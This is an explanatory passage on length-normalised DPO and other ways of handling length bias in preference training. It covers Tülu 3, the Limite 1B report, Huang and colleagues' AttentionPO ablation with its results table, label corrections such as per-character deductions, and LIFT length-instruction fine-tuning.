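Published recipes use length-normalised DPO more than these mixed results might suggest. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues compared it with SimPO, ordinary DPO and PPO for *Tülu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. Length-normalised DPO had the best average score on their benchmarks, and they used it for the released models. The institute then based the post-training of its OLMo 2 models on the same recipe. The benchmark average suggests that length normalisation need not harm general ability, but it doesn't show whether the answers became shorter.

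*Limite 1B*, a 2026 technical report on a small model for mathematics, describes length-normalised DPO with a frozen reference model. The developers first trained the model to imitate a larger one, then used the result as both the starting policy and the reference for one epoch of DPO. With β = 5, they made 140 updates of 128 pairs each, about 18,000 pairs in total. A large Qwen3 model wrote the chosen solutions, and a much smaller one wrote the rejected solutions.

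Both models wrote out their reasoning, and the pairs could be very long because the context allowed 65,536 tokens. With so many tokens, a tiny change in each can dominate the sum. Suppose the chosen solution has 20,000 tokens, the rejected one has 5,000, and training has lowered every token's log-probability by 0.001. With β = 0.1, DPO's reward gap is −1.5, even though the change per token is the same for both solutions. Dividing each reward by the solution's length makes the gap zero. Averaging is therefore more clearly useful for long reasoning than for chat answers of a few hundred tokens.

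The finished model's competition scores can't show how much the DPO loss contributed, because the model went through three rounds of reinforcement learning and two more stages of supervised fine-tuning after DPO.

### Does averaging optimise the wrong reward?

Huang and colleagues argue that length normalisation departs from the goal of RLHF, because the policy should maximise the total reward of a response, whereas the normalised loss corresponds to maximising its average reward per token. They offer this as a possible explanation for a poor result but do not prove it.

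The argument is easiest to follow from DPO's own formula for the reward. Dividing it by length gives

$$\frac{r(x,y)}{|y|} = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \frac{\beta\log Z(x)}{|y|}.$$

Dividing the reward by length can reverse which response ranks higher. If a 400-token response has a reward of 4 and a 200-token response has a reward of 3, the longer one has the higher total reward, but the shorter one has the higher reward per token (0.015 against 0.010). In DPO, the partition term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels. Here it is divided by each response's length, so it doesn't cancel when the lengths differ. The normalised loss therefore doesn't inherit DPO's proof that it finds the optimal policy for the RLHF objective.

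That is a real drawback in theory, but the ranking in the example doesn't carry over directly to training. Annotators judge whole responses, and the normalised loss uses their labels unchanged. If they chose the 400-token response, the loss still trains the policy to prefer it. Normalisation does change how far the policy can move from the reference model. For a given reward gap, DPO requires the same difference between the two summed log-ratios whatever the responses' lengths. The normalised loss applies that requirement to the per-token averages instead, so the policy's total departure from the reference model can grow with length.

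The poor result comes from an ablation of AttentionPO, a variant of DPO that gives some tokens more weight than others. Before training, the reference model reads both responses and judges which is better. AttentionPO measures how much attention the model pays to each token when it gives its verdict, and uses these values as weights that add up to one within each response. It then multiplies each response's weighted average by its length, so the scale matches DPO's. The ablation leaves out that multiplication. Huang and colleagues ran it on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

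| Loss | LC win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.0% | 44.7% | 6.73 | 54.0% |
| AttentionPO | 60.8% | 58.3% | 7.19 | 52.1% |
| AttentionPO with length normalisation | 62.0% | 55.7% | 6.79 | 44.6% |

Length normalisation raised the LC win rate slightly and lowered the other three scores. A badly scaled β is unlikely to explain the lower scores, because Huang and colleagues raised it from 0.005 to 2.0, close to the 1.8 needed to offset dividing by the average response length of about 360 tokens.

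Shorter answers could explain part of the result. They would lower the raw win rate and the Arena-Hard score, which don't correct for length, without lowering the LC win rate. But the answer lengths are unknown, so a loss of quality is just as plausible, especially for the 7.5-point drop on Arena-Hard.

The experiment is also a poor test of the reward-per-token explanation because the two responses in each pair were similar in length. Chosen responses averaged 357 tokens and rejected ones 366. Ranking by total reward and ranking by average reward give the same order when lengths are equal, so the objection should matter most when lengths differ widely.

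With UltraFeedback's own pairs, which differ more in average length, normalisation improved DPO on Mistral Base by about five points on each of LC win rate, raw win rate and Arena-Hard. If optimising the average were a serious mistake, the harm should have shown up there. Meng and colleagues' explanation, that normalisation helps when chosen responses are longer and may not otherwise, fits both their own results and Huang and colleagues' ablation. It rests on very few models, but developers can compare the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses before training.

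### Changing the data

If length bias comes from labels that favour long answers, developers can correct the labels without changing the loss. One way is to select pairs so that the chosen response is longer as often as it is shorter. Training then cannot lower the average DPO loss just by making all the responses more probable.

Balancing preference data by length has had mixed results. In Singhal and colleagues' PPO experiments, it made answers shorter than the SFT model's on Stack, but on RLCD it barely reduced the reward model's bias toward longer answers. It also can't remove the bias in DPO's gradient weights, which appears whenever log-ratios fall. Selecting pairs also discards comparisons that may contain useful information about quality.

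Developers who generate their own preference data can correct for length when they label it, as Chen and colleagues did with their per-character deduction. A moderate deduction raised the LC win rate, but a stronger one lowered it again. The correction is easy to add to a pipeline that already scores several answers to each prompt, and annotators don't have to repeat any work.

In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) instead add length limits to prompts. Their method, Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT), inserts an instruction such as "Answer in 200 words or less" and changes the preference label if necessary. Suppose the 400-token response is the better of the example pair. It remains the chosen response when the prompt has no limit, but the labels swap if the prompt sets a limit that only the 200-token response meets. The policy can then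 train on both versions with the ordinary DPO loss.

LIFT makes length a poor shortcut because the same long response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other, so the policy can't identify the better response without using the instruction. Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues found that models trained this way kept to length limits much more reliably than models trained with standard DPO. The method doesn't settle how long an answer should be when the user gives no limit, because the original labels still apply to those prompts, along with any length preference they contain.
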